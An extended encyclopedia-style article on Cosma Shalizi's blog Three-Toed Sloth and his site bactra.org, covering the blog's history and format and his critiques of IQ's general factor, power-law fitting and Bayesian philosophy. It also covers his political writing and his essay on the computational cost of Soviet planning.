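# Cosma Shalizi's Three-Toed Sloth and bactra.org: history, slant and reach

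## The author, the site and how the blog works, from the 1990s to 2026

Three-Toed Sloth is the weblog of Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It has run since January 2003 on bactra.org, Shalizi's personal site, whose oldest material went online in 1994. The blog covers statistics, networks, economics, politics, the history of ideas and many novels. Its longer posts include attacks on IQ research and an essay on the mathematics of Soviet planning, which also ran on Crooked Timber, a group blog by academics. In a short 2010 post, Shalizi argued that the Singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence makes change too fast to foresee, had already happened. Academic papers on AI later drew on that argument.

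Shalizi took a physics degree at Berkeley in 1993 and a physics doctorate at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 2001, according to his university biography, *Cosma Shalizi*. According to an old autobiographical page, *Cosma*, he worked at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, from 1998 to 2002, then spent three years as a post-doctoral researcher at the University of Michigan's Center for the Study of Complex Systems. He joined Carnegie Mellon's statistics department in June 2005 as a visiting assistant professor and is now an associate professor there, with joint appointments in machine learning, neuroscience and public policy.

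On his departmental page, Shalizi describes complex systems as having many variables that depend strongly on one another and cannot be reduced to a handful of summary variables. Much of his early research concerned "statistical complexity", the amount of information about a system's past needed to predict its future as well as possible. He later turned to estimating these optimal predictors from limited data, and then to networks, causal inference and heavy-tailed distributions. He also writes about most of these subjects on the blog, usually with more humour.

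### Notebooks, reviews and old books

The site began as a list of keywords for a program that Shalizi never wrote. In September 1994, as a twenty-year-old graduate student, he wanted software to pick out the interesting posts from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. He wrote down some keywords for the filter, began to expand them into reading lists and small essays for reasons he no longer remembers, and put the document online because he had just learned HTML. In *30 Years of Notebooks* (2024) he dates this to 3 October 1994, but says he may have chosen that date afterwards. The few people who read the file urged him to break it up, and on 13 March 1995 he split it into one page per topic, with the most recently edited first, an order the Notebooks have kept ever since.

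Shalizi now has more than 400 notebooks, on subjects from stochastic processes to Sumeria. He explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about the Notebooks* that he writes them primarily for himself, and that they hold references, puzzles, half-made connections and, unavoidably, mistakes. Many are nearly empty, which annoyed people who arrived from search engines, and Shalizi advises them there to ask a librarian. Each notebook is a simple HTML file that he edits in Emacs, a text editor, and for the first ten years he published one by copying the file into a folder. Some notebooks have grown into papers, but many more that he meant to develop into papers never did. The format has had at least one imitator, the statistician Alex Reinhart, who cheerfully admits in his own notebooks that he stole the idea.

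The rest of bactra.org is a personal site in the style that preceded blogs. *Cosma's Home Page*, most of which dates from before 2020, lists the Bactra Review, a collection of 130-odd book reviews on any subject, all by Shalizi. At one time he wrote half a dozen every few weeks. He also put old books online as a hobby, starting with strange ones about the future, as well as other people's poems. Other pages hold teaching notes, popular science articles for the Santa Fe Institute's bulletin, and older essays that he labels even more pretentious than the rest. The home page has few pictures and takes its headings from Talking Heads lyrics. Shalizi is proud that another site named it the worst home page ever.

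### The first ten years of the blog

Shalizi used the weblog for writing that he describes on his home page as too occasional for research, reviews or even notes. The main source for its history is *Ten Years of Sloth*, an anniversary post of 16 March 2013. Shalizi could not give the exact day in January 2003 when he started, because moving between three pieces of software had scrambled the dates on his files. He began on Blogger, a free hosted service, then moved to Movable Type, which bloggers installed on their own servers, and finally to Blosxom, a small program that builds a weblog from a folder of text files. Blosxom suited him because he already kept his notes that way, and in March 2004 he moved the Notebooks into it too. The blog's name comes from a family joke about how slowly he did everything as a boy.

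By the anniversary he had written 1,071 posts and about 600,000 words, or two posts a week averaging about 560 words each. Their length varies widely. The whole of a June 2003 post, *On a Talk by Persi Diaconis*, is two lines of dialogue in which one person predicts that the mathematician's talk will open with card tricks and end in impenetrable measure theory, and the other declines the bet. Other posts are as long as a journal article.

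Shalizi judged that the blog was at its best from 2005 to 2010, after he had learned how to use the medium and before work and sloth reduced him to posting notices about lecture notes. He joined Carnegie Mellon in 2005, and the job was already taking time from the blog by March 2010, when *36-490, Undergraduate Research, Spring 2010* introduced a page of course materials as what he had been doing instead of blogging. He also credits the blog with bringing him prizes, friends and some help in getting the job.

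The anniversary post also contains his fullest account of why he writes the blog. He reasons that because a few people will listen to him on a handful of subjects, he is obliged to try to do some good with that influence. He is most comfortable with the negative tools of critique, debunking and sarcasm, and he thinks their value, if they have any, lies in helping readers see how they could do better themselves. The twenty favourites he lists at the end only partly fit this description. They include debunkings of bad econophysics and of the general factor of intelligence, but also pieces on the neuropsychologist A. R. Luria and on the history of Inner Asia as traced through its intestinal bacteria.

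### How a post is put together

*How Statistics and Machine Learning Came To Have Two Different Kinds of Kernel Methods*, posted on 27 February 2026, shows most of the blog's habits. It opens with an "attention conservation notice", a mock warning that gives readers reasons to stop. This one describes the post as recycled teaching material and amateur history about a confusing term in two arcane disciplines, which will not help anyone practise either. The device comes from the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who put such notices at the head of the Viridian Notes, the e-mail bulletins of an environmental design movement he launched in the late 1990s. Shalizi's notices are partly jokes at his own expense, but they are also useful because they usually describe a post's subject and difficulty accurately.

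Then comes the argument, mathematics included. Statisticians use the word "kernel" for two families of prediction methods. Kernel smoothing predicts the value at a point $x$ by averaging the observed values $y_i$, with most weight on the observations nearest to $x$:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i} \frac{G(x-x_i)}{\sum_{j} G(x-x_j)}\, y_i$$

Here $G$ is typically a bump-shaped function such as the bell curve. The "kernel machines" that became popular in the 1990s predict with a different formula:

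$$R(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$$

Here $K$ compares two points in a way that lets the model use a huge, even infinite, set of functions without calculating each one. The weights $\alpha_i$ do not depend on $x$, but the smoother's denominator does, so no fixed set of weights will make the two formulas agree everywhere, even if both use the same bell curve. Shalizi leaves the proof as an exercise. He traces both uses of the word "kernel" to integrals in mathematical physics, which the leading statisticians of the 1950s knew well because they had trained as mathematicians.

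Shalizi puts his digressions in footnotes marked with asterisks. In one, he notes that the statistician Emanuel Parzen introduced versions of both methods within a couple of years, and proposes a history-of-science paper on the coincidence that would fascinate perhaps a dozen people. He also adds dated updates after the footnoted text. In one from 6 March, he jokes that the smoothers at least did not give their technique a misleading psychological name, referring to "attention", the component of language models that he regards as kernel smoothing. In another, dated 11 March 2025 but evidently written in 2026, he reports checking the sources and finding that David Hilbert used the German *Kern* in 1904 and that "kernel" was established in English by 1909. He corrected the sentence in the main text but kept his original admission of ignorance beside the answer.

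The post ends with its categories, "Enigmas of Chance" and "Mathematics". Economics goes under "The Dismal Science" and teaching under "Corrupting the Young". Some posts also have a "manual trackback", a list of sites that link to the post. Trackback was a feature of early 2000s blog software that automatically notified one site when another linked to it. Shalizi keeps his list by hand, and the economist Brad DeLong appears in it under both the 2013 anniversary post and a course announcement from April 2025.

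The blog has no comment section, so Shalizi alone decides which objections appear there. Readers who disagree can send him mail or write on their own sites, and he likewise replies to other people's blogs on his own. In January 2025 he answered an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell, a frequent collaborator, with a full post, remarking that it could have been a comment but that he felt like pretending it was 2010. He adds corrections as dated updates, so readers can see what he first wrote and when he changed his mind.

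### Books to read while the algae grow

The most regular feature is a monthly set of book notes, "Books to Read While the Algae Grow in Your Fur". The title refers to the green algae that live in sloths' coats. In the notices for these posts, Shalizi routinely says that he has no taste and no qualifications to give opinions on the subjects of the month's books. He files light fiction under "mind candy" and often covers it in a few sentences. Harder books sometimes get an essay. In March 2025, after a year of working through the textbook on analytic combinatorics with pencil and paper, he explained how the method counts complicated objects by turning the counts into the coefficients of a function.

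The notes for June 2026 cover three novels and *The Blueprint*, a case for market socialism by Mike Beggs, Ben Burgis and Bhaskar Sunkara. Shalizi calls it the best such case since the 1980s but spends most of the entry on what might go wrong. In the book's plan, workers own and vote in the firms that employ them. Suppose a chemical engineering firm needs janitors. If they join as voting members, they share in the firm's profits, but if they form a separate cleaning collective, they probably earn less, because the cleaning business is easier to enter and more competitive. Somebody has to decide where one firm ends and the next begins, and he thinks the book underestimates how bitter that could become. He also worries that the public bankers who finance new firms will either do the job badly or grow rich and powerful. He doesn't think any of these problems is fatal to the plan. At the end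 of the entry, he discloses that one of the authors sent him an advance copy and that he wrote a blurb for it.

### A slower pace

After 2013 the blog slowed sharply. One rough measure is its ["Self-Centered"] category, which collects posts about Shalizi's own work, talks and habits. It contains more than 120 titles from the first decade, through the anniversary post, and only ten from the next twelve years. The oldest titles include "Procrastinating? Me?" and "How to Not Blog for a Month", which suggest that Shalizi felt guilty about not posting from the start.

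As of April 2026, the archive held nine posts from 2025, compared with an average of about 105 a year in the blog's first decade. Five date from April 2025 and three are monthly book notes. The number of posts has fallen more than the amount of writing, however. One of the April posts, an essay on language models, is almost 3,900 words long, about seven times the average length of a post in the first decade.

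Shalizi posted nothing new between 28 September 2025 and 27 February 2026, then published four posts in three weeks. Much of what he published came from old files. The September post, *Unsolicited Opinions*, was a list of assertions he had last revised in early 2022. An essay on why the web keeps centralising dated from 2018. The oldest piece was a two-page mathematical fragment from March 2004, an attempt to measure how much one must know about a network to predict whether two of its members have a tie. He released it in *Statistical Complexity of Link Prediction* (2026) and added a new case, in which each member belongs to a hidden group and the chance of a tie depends only on the two members' groups. In a large enough network of this kind, the information needed is at most twice the entropy, or average uncertainty, of a single member's group label.

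He said he publishes such scraps because of two graduate school mentors, who used to answer his ideas by pulling decades-old unfinished notes from a filing cabinet. It irritated him intensely that they had never published them. Now a middle-aged professor with a large folder of half-finished projects, he has more sympathy for them but wants to do better.

Shalizi kept clearing out old drafts into the summer of 2026, which complicates any count by year. He finished his book notes for July and September 2025 in 2026 but dated them to those original months, bringing the total for 2025 to at least eleven. Similar notes are dated 31 March 2026 but were not yet in the archive in late April. In *Algal Programming Note* (7 July 2026), he explained that he was polishing old drafts to avoid half a dozen research projects, and called his blog a desultory instance of "a moribund medium". He added that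 he might roll a die the next day to choose what to edit.

Shalizi now updates the Notebooks, the reading lists he began in 1994, far more often than the blog he added to them nine years later. In early October 2026 their index showed more than 180 pages edited that year, about a hundred of them since the start of July, and the latest on 6 October. An edit may add only one reference, and a large share of the older pages have the same timestamp, 21 April 2025, 21:17, which suggests a bulk change to the files rather than individual edits.

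## Criticism of bad statistics, 2003 to 2010

Many of the blog's debunkings from its first decade show that the pattern offered as evidence for a popular quantitative claim would also appear if the claim were false. Shalizi and two colleagues described the general problem in a grant proposal that he posted as *Model Complexity and Prediction Error in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2010). Economists often treat a model's good fit to the data as evidence that its picture of the economy is right, because they think a wrong model would be unlikely to fit. Judging that argument requires knowing how well bad models can fit. Shalizi pursued the general problem at greatest length for IQ tests, and his work on power laws had the most effect on other researchers.

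### The general factor of intelligence

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on others. Around 1900, the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general ability, now called *g*, that contributes to every test alongside an ability specific to that test. His theory implied that scores on different tests would be uncorrelated among people with equal *g*, but larger data sets showed that they were still correlated. Later psychologists allowed several factors and kept the name *g* for the largest, or for a single factor at the top of a hierarchy. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay of about 11,000 words, Shalizi objects that such a factor will appear whenever all the tests correlate positively, whatever the reason.

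The algebra is short. The simplest way to extract a factor is to look for the weighted sum of test scores that has the largest variance. Suppose each score has variance 1, the squares of the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$. The variance of the weighted sum is then

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j r_{ij}$$

If every $r_{ij}$ is positive, giving two tests weights of opposite signs reduces this total, so the best weights all have the same sign. Every test therefore correlates positively with the best weighted sum, or "loads positively" on the factor. Shalizi derives this from the Frobenius-Perron theorem, which applies to any table of positive numbers.

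Take three tests, each correlated 0.3 with the other two:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best weights are equal, and the variance of the weighted sum, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table, is $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so one factor describes 53% of it, and each test has a loading of 0.73. Ten tests with the same correlations would give 37%. Strict factor analysis, which Shalizi used in his simulations, excludes the variance unique to each test and gives a lower figure of 30% here, but the loadings are still all positive. He reports that *g* typically describes around a third of the variance on real intelligence tests.

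Shalizi had his computer fill in correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random positive numbers, to see how much of the variance a single factor would describe if the correlations meant nothing. Across a thousand tables, one factor described 47% of the variance on average. In his first table it described 56%, and when he dropped the test that fitted worst, the figure rose to 68%. He suspects that psychologists do something similar when they accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates well with the old ones.

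Factor analysis remains useful for summarising data, and Shalizi teaches it. In one of his class examples, the first factor extracted from measurements of various cars is roughly their size. He objects to using the method to discover causes, and compares this to telling the time with a stopped clock, which may be right but provides no evidence about the time.

### Thomson's model

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1914 that the correlations need not have a common cause. If a mind has 1,000 independent abilities, and each test score is the sum of 300 of them drawn at random, any two tests will share about 90 abilities by chance. Their expected correlation is therefore $90/300 = 0.3$, as in the table above. Yet none of these abilities is general, and being good at one does not make a person more likely to be good at another.

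The resemblance goes further. If test $i$ draws on a fraction $q_i$ of the abilities, its expected correlation with test $j$ is

$$\frac{q_i q_j}{\sqrt{q_i}\sqrt{q_j}} = \sqrt{q_i}\,\sqrt{q_j}$$

A single general factor with loadings of $\sqrt{q_i}$ and $\sqrt{q_j}$ would produce the same correlation. Spearman's own check, whether any correlation remains after holding the general factor constant, cannot distinguish between the two theories.

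Shalizi ran a slightly more elaborate version with 11 tests, the number in a version of the Wechsler test for adults. Each test used between 1 and 500 abilities from a common pool of 500, plus up to 500 of its own, for a total of 2,766 abilities, only three of which contributed to all 11 tests. He generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people, added a little noise, and ran a standard factor analysis. One factor described 48% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96. A standard test did not reject the hypothesis that one factor was enough to explain the correlations (p = 0.71). When he repeated the exercise a thousand times, the average share was 29%, and he admits that his first run made the factor look stronger than usual.

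He also thinks heritability does not show that *g* is real. Height and blood triglycerides are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, but the sum is meaningless. If Thomson's independent abilities are heritable, the illusory general factor will be as well. In companion posts from the same period, he argues that the heritability of IQ is hard to estimate and does not indicate how much a change in environment could alter IQ.

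### Replies to the essay on g

People came to cite the essay regularly in online arguments about IQ. The blogger Dalliard wrote the fullest reply, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013), and joked in it that as any such discussion grows longer, the probability that someone links to Shalizi approaches 1.

Dalliard accepts the algebra but rejects Shalizi's suggestion that the tests correlate because psychologists design them to. Several test makers tried hard to avoid a general factor and found one anyway. Psychologists who considered *g* a statistical artefact designed the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, yet all of its 29 subtests correlate positively. In a study of twins reared apart, participants took 42 tests from three separately designed batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive. This is a good correction, but Shalizi's main argument requires only that the correlations are positive,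 and elsewhere in the essay he says that pretty much any battery of mental tests will show this.

Dalliard also shows that Shalizi overstated things when he wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had made a case for *g* except through invalid arguments from factor analysis. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had published a book of nearly 700 pages in 1998 that drew on genetics, brain physiology, reaction times and practical prediction. Some of the predictive evidence is strong. In a large British study that Dalliard cites, *g* at age 11 accounted for about 59% of the differences in mathematics exam results some five years later. But Shalizi had conceded for the sake of argument that IQ predicts such things, and prediction alone does not reveal a cause. He points out that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better.

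Dalliard and Shalizi disagree less than their tone suggests. Dalliard compares *g* to height, which is the sum of many bone lengths but still a real dimension on which people differ, and concludes that Thomson's model would explain *g* rather than abolish it. Shalizi disputes the further claim that this dimension has a single underlying cause. A participant in *g a statistical myth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought Dalliard had read Shalizi uncharitably, because Shalizi explicitly says the model is not a serious account of how thought works. The same participant wanted Shalizi to offer a credible alternative that fits the data. Dalliard's reading does have some basis, since Shalizi also calls Thomson's model much closer to the evidence than the factor models are.

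Shalizi wrote in a footnote that different test batteries would find the same *g* only by sheer luck. Some of the best evidence against the essay contradicts this. Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard tested the claim on 500 Dutch seamen in *Still just 1 g* (2008). The general factors from most of the five batteries correlated at 0.95 or higher. The exception was a battery of four similar puzzles, whose lowest correlation with another battery's factor was 0.77. Floyd and colleagues compared six children's tests in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (2013) and found correlations from 0.89 to above 0.95. Method still matters, however. In *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (2010), Major warned that small batteries give poor estimates of *g*, especially with principal components, the simple method in the three-test example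 above.

These results show that *g* is more than an accident of which tests a psychologist chooses, but not that it is one thing, because Thomson's model can produce them too. If each test in two batteries draws on 300 abilities picked at random from the same pool of 1,000, its expected correlation with tests in the other battery is the same as with those in its own. Analyzing both batteries together would yield one shared factor.

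Other evidence might separate the theories. Jensen argued that if tests overlap as Thomson supposed, brain damage that ruins one ability should also harm the abilities that correlate with it, which does not always happen. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the facts behind this and similar objections are robust. They prefer mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier. Mutualism produces positive correlations even if the limits on each person's separate abilities are unrelated, and its simplest form implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model. They also note that a century of research has brought no agreement about what *g* is. There is little direct evidence for mutualism, and a recent reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects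 between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputes a 2026 study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren that had seemed to support it.

The essay refutes the inference from positive correlations and a large first factor to a single cause, but as Shalizi says, it leaves open whether such a cause exists. He also concedes that his version of Thomson's model works too well, because it easily passes statistical tests for a single factor that real intelligence test scores fail. In his notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010, updated July 2025), he is still looking for a way to tell Thomson's model from factor models. A factor model with fewer factors than tests confines people's expected scores to a flat surface of lower dimension, and he thinks Thomson's model imposes no such limit.

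### Power laws

Physicists and other scientists have reported power laws in city sizes, earthquakes, word counts and much else. In a power law, the probability density at $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, usually only above some cutoff $x_{\min}$. Very large values are rare but much less so than under a bell curve. With $\alpha = 2.5$, for example, the chance of exceeding a value falls about 32-fold each time the value grows tenfold. Taking logarithms gives

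$$\ln p(x) = -\alpha \ln x + \text{constant}$$

so the distribution is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. For over a century, researchers had drawn such plots, fitted a line and announced a power law.

Shalizi had long mocked this practice on the blog and complained that he ought to be writing a paper about it instead. The paper came out in June 2007. His co-author Aaron Clauset recalled in *Power laws and all that jazz* (2007) that his own interest had grown out of work on the frequency of severe terrorist attacks. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew samples of 100 points from power-law, log-normal and exponential distributions, and all three looked roughly straight on the logarithmic plot. The fitted lines were often wrong even when the data did follow a power law. On 10,000 artificial points with a true exponent of 2.5,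 a line fitted to the histogram gave estimates between about 1.2 and 1.5, with error bars too small to reveal the error. Lines fitted to cumulative counts did much better.

They replaced the ruler with a procedure. For continuous data, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the exponent, the value that makes the observed data most probable, is

$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \left(\ln x_i - \ln x_{\min}\right)$$

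where $n$ counts the observations above the cutoff and $m$ is how far, on average, their logarithms lie above the logarithm of the cutoff. On the artificial data it gave 2.50. The formula needs a cutoff, and a bad choice spoils it: if the cutoff is too low, points that do not follow the power law bias the estimate, and if it is too high, good data go to waste. Clauset and colleagues try every plausible cutoff and keep the one that minimises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions.

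Any data set has a best-fitting power law, so the researcher also has to check whether the fit is good enough. To do this, the researcher generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted model, fits a new power law to each, and counts how many match their own fit worse than the real data match theirs. If no more than a tenth do, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law. The essay on *g* also uses simulated data to test a claim, but here the data are simulated as if the claim were true.

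Passing the test still proves little, especially in a small sample, because another distribution might fit just as well. The last step therefore compares the likelihood of the data under the power law with their likelihood under each alternative. A method that the economist Quang Vuong devised in 1989 shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Often there is not enough data to tell which distribution fits better.

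They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, from the words in *Moby-Dick* to deaths in wars. Seven failed the goodness-of-fit test outright, including earthquake intensities and the fortunes of the richest Americans. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had begun the study of power laws in the 1890s with the distribution of wealth. Most of the other 17 data sets were compatible with both a power law and some alternative. They found the case for a power law truly convincing only for word frequencies.

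Shalizi announced the paper on his blog in *So You Think You Have a Power Law* (2007), where he makes the same case in seven points with hardly any mathematics. He writes that many distributions look straight on these plots, and that fitting a line by regression "makes the baby Gauss cry". He reports that the log-normal was almost always competitive with the power law and sometimes substantially better, and that about half the data sets fitted better with an exponential cut-off, which makes gigantic events much rarer. He predicts that half or more of each issue of the journal *Physica A* would disappear if its authors took his advice. He is more lenient about poor fits in the post than in the paper, demanding a compelling excuse only when the chance of so bad a fit is about one in a thousand.

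His last point is that readers should ask whether they care about the distribution's exact shape. For many purposes it is enough to know that very large values are fairly common. The shape matters when someone extrapolates to events larger than any on record, such as the next great earthquake, because distributions that agree over the observed range can give very different predictions beyond it.

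Shalizi hoped that science journalists would begin to get the message within five to ten years. He reported in *Output Summary* (2009) that by the end of that year the paper was already his most cited by a wide margin, though he still saw plenty of people using the old methods.

The biggest later dispute was over networks. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert had proposed that many networks are "scale-free", meaning that the number of links per node follows a power law, because new nodes prefer to attach to well-connected ones. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Clauset tested nearly a thousand networks with methods derived from the 2007 paper. They found the strongest kind of evidence for scale-free structure in only about 4%, and for most networks a log-normal fitted as well as a power law or better. Barabási objected that real networks grow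 through several processes at once, so nobody should expect a pure power law. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues answered in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019) that scale-free networks are not rare under a looser definition, which lets the distribution depart from a pure power law as long as its tail keeps the same exponent in the limit.

Much of this dispute is therefore about what the word should mean. The looser definition is respectable, and Clauset and colleagues had mentioned it in 2007 as common among statisticians. It is also a weaker condition, so a claim that a network meets it is harder to refute with finite data. Broido and Clauset's result counts against inferring a pure power law from a straight-looking plot, but it does not rule out preferential attachment as one of the forces that shaped a network.

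### The quarrel with Bayesian philosophy

In the power-law post, Shalizi mentions that "error statistics" shaped his and his co-authors' thinking, although they chose not to make a fuss about it. Error statistics is the philosopher Deborah Mayo's approach, which holds that data support a claim only if they come from a test that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. This principle comes close to describing the blog's method, and it conflicts with a popular philosophy of Bayesian statistics.

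A Bayesian gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability and revises it in the light of data $x$ by Bayes's rule:

$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(x \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Many philosophers treat Bayesian updating as the model of rational learning. Shalizi accepts Bayes's theorem, as everyone does, but objects to what goes into it. One of his objections is that no prior can represent complete ignorance. In *Uniform Probability on Infinite Spaces Considered Harmful* (2009), he considers someone who wants to treat all whole numbers as equally likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they add up to zero if each number has probability zero, and to infinity if each has the same positive probability, so no such distribution exists under the ordinary rules. He regards a prior as a technical device that makes estimates more stable but adds some bias.

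His other objection is that all the hypotheses may be wrong. Bayes's rule only moves probability among the listed hypotheses, so the least bad one can end up with nearly all of it. In a technical paper of 2009, Shalizi worked out when this kind of convergence happens. He also wrote a post about the work, "Bayes < Darwin-Wallace", which he later included among his twenty favourites in *Ten Years of Sloth*. Bayes's rule has the same form as a basic equation of natural selection, with hypotheses as the competing types and $P(x \mid h)$ as their fitness. But nothing in the rule corresponds to mutation, so new hypotheses have to come from somewhere else.

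The quarrel led to a collaboration with Andrew Gelman, a leading Bayesian statistician at Columbia University. Their *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that good Bayesian statisticians do not work the way Bayesian philosophy describes. They build a model, fit it with Bayes's rule, then use it to generate fake data. If the real data look unlike the fake data, they conclude that the model, including its prior, is wrong and change it. This check is an attempt to refute the model, and it is not an application of Bayes's rule. A common objection is that the check tests the model on the same data used to fit it, which makes a bad model harder to catch.

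A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of responses to Mayo's book, calls the result "falsificationist Bayesianism" and treats the paper as its main statement. The contributor is intrigued that Gelman considers this philosophy essentially error-statistical, given that Mayo and Shalizi both lean against Bayesianism. The contributor adds that Gelman acknowledges the philosophy is underdeveloped.

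## Politics, economics and Crooked Timber, 2003 to 2015

Shalizi writes about politics from the left, but he is as suspicious of left-wing arguments as he is of bad statistics. He stated his position most plainly in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (June 2012), after some readers had misunderstood it. He describes it as old-fashioned social democracy or market socialism, which the economist Robert Heilbroner used to call a "slightly imaginary Sweden". He considers the previous thirty years of dismantling economic safeguards criminal folly, but he often can't see what should replace the present arrangements. He thinks 401(k) plans, the American retirement accounts whose payout depends on investment returns, have failed everyone except the financial industry. But he doesn't think the country can go back to the older company pensions, because they depended on people staying at one stable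 firm for decades.

The blog's category names show the same sympathies, with some irony. Shalizi files posts about socialism under "The Progressive Forces" and filed his 2010 post on the Singularity under "The Great Transformation", the title of Karl Polanyi's 1944 book on the making of market society.

He is also impatient with the left's fondness for leaderless groups. In *Unsolicited Opinions*, he writes that "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay from the early 1970s by the feminist Jo Freeman, explains a great deal about modern life. Freeman argues that groups without formal leaders end up with informal ones, whom nobody can hold to account. Shalizi adds that if the problem is powerful people who answer to nobody, organising as a network makes it worse. Two lines later he criticises markets, writing that competition weakens and markets fail when large producers have lower costs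 than small ones.

### A guest at Crooked Timber

Shalizi first wrote for Crooked Timber in 2006, at the invitation of Henry Farrell and the blog's other members. He published eleven posts from 24 July to 4 August. Several were about science, including an obituary of the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a post on how the physics of disordered systems might explain the sense organs.

Shalizi's political posts rely on sarcasm, which he later named among his most comfortable tools. Rick Santorum, then a Republican senator for Pennsylvania, had accused scientists who supported embryonic stem cell research of a utilitarian, materialistic outlook. Shalizi wrote that he would vote more happily in November because his ballot would play a part in the age-old struggle between utilitarian materialism and deontological idealism. In another post, he defended Juan Cole, a historian of the Middle East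 whom Yale had decided not to hire after a controversy over his blog. Cole's critics portrayed him as a ranting fanatic, but Shalizi, who had sat in on his seminar on millenarian movements at Michigan, wrote that nothing could be further from the truth. He also sorted seven bloggers who had commented on the affair into "yay", "hiss" and "null result".

He was more constructive in "One Big Mutual Fund, or, The Ownership Society", the second of two proposals for reforming large companies. The title combines the American syndicalist slogan "One Big Union" with President George W. Bush's "Ownership Society". The first proposal was about making managers serve their long-term shareholders, and the second was about who should benefit if they do. In the attention conservation notice, he calls his answer a wacky quasi-socialist scheme that would neither respect the sanctity of private enterprise nor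 make work less alienating.

Shalizi remained a guest. Farrell (2012) introduced a discussion of Francis Spufford's novel in *Red Plenty Seminar* and listed the regular members taking part, without including Shalizi. By then the two were working together on an essay about "cognitive democracy", the idea that democracies are good at solving complex problems.

Shalizi took up a similar theme in "Dissent Is the Health of the Democratic State", a Crooked Timber post of 16 February 2013 about a book by the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson. Knight and Johnson argue that a large society will always have politics, because its members depend on one another but have different interests and ideas. People can hardly ever know in advance which institution will best solve a given problem, or when changed conditions will make an old one fail. They therefore need to experiment with institutions,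 and need other institutions to monitor the experiments and decide when to stop them. Knight and Johnson give that role to democracy. Shalizi thought these ideas important, even profound, but predicted that the book would have next to no impact because it was so diffusely written. He noted that Knight and Johnson carefully examine the claim that markets should be the default institution before rejecting it, whereas he would simply mock it.

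He later contributed an essay of more than 5,000 words on Ken MacLeod's science fiction. In it he supplies real intellectual ancestors for an ideology that MacLeod invented and Shalizi does not accept.

### Planning as a mathematical problem

Spufford's *Red Plenty* is about Soviet scientists who hoped to use mathematics and computers to make central planning work. Its hero is based on Leonid Kantorovich, who invented linear programming in the late 1930s. Shalizi loved the book. On 30 May 2012 he posted *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay of more than 7,800 words, on both blogs. In it he asks whether anyone could have carried out Kantorovich's idea.

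A planner chooses a list of outputs $y$. Another list, $v$, gives the relative value of each good, $x$ gives the available resources, and the table $C$ shows how much of each resource a unit of each good requires. The planner's problem is

$$\max_{y}\; v\cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Cy \le x$$

A hypothetical factory makes diapers and towels. Each diaper uses one unit of cotton and one minute of machine time, and each towel uses three units of cotton and one minute. The factory has 12,000 units of cotton and 8,000 minutes, and a towel is worth two diapers. Making only diapers or only towels yields a total value of 8,000. The best plan is 6,000 diapers and 2,000 towels, which uses up both resources and yields 10,000. One more unit of cotton would raise the total by 0.5, which is the "shadow price" of cotton.

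For a whole country, the planners would need to know the relative value of everything, every resource and every technique of production. Factory managers would lie to them about the last two, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for that. He concentrates on the computing time. For a problem with $n$ variables, $m$ constraints and a tolerated error of $\epsilon$, the best guarantee is that the number of arithmetic operations is proportional to

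$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

If the number of constraints grows with the number of goods, the computation required grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$. Shalizi took the number of goods from the economist Alec Nove, who reported that the Soviet Union had 12 million identifiably different products in 1983. A desktop computer of 2012 could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously reduced to one second.

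But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables and the computing time rises by a factor of $1{,}000^{3.5}$, or about 30 billion, from one second to a thousand years. If the planners also distinguish goods by the month in which people need them, they have 12,000 times as many variables as at the start. Computing the plan then takes about $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ times as long as it did at the start, or six million years.

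Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because the error enters the formula only through its logarithm, so allowing an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million just halves the time. Planners also can't easily divide the economy into parts and optimise each alone, because every part competes for the same labour. If computing speed kept doubling every year and a half, they would have to wait about half a century for hardware that could handle a thousand locations, and more than a century for a million. Shalizi would gladly read a novel in which planning becomes feasible in the early 22nd century, but he does not take the idea seriously as a forecast.

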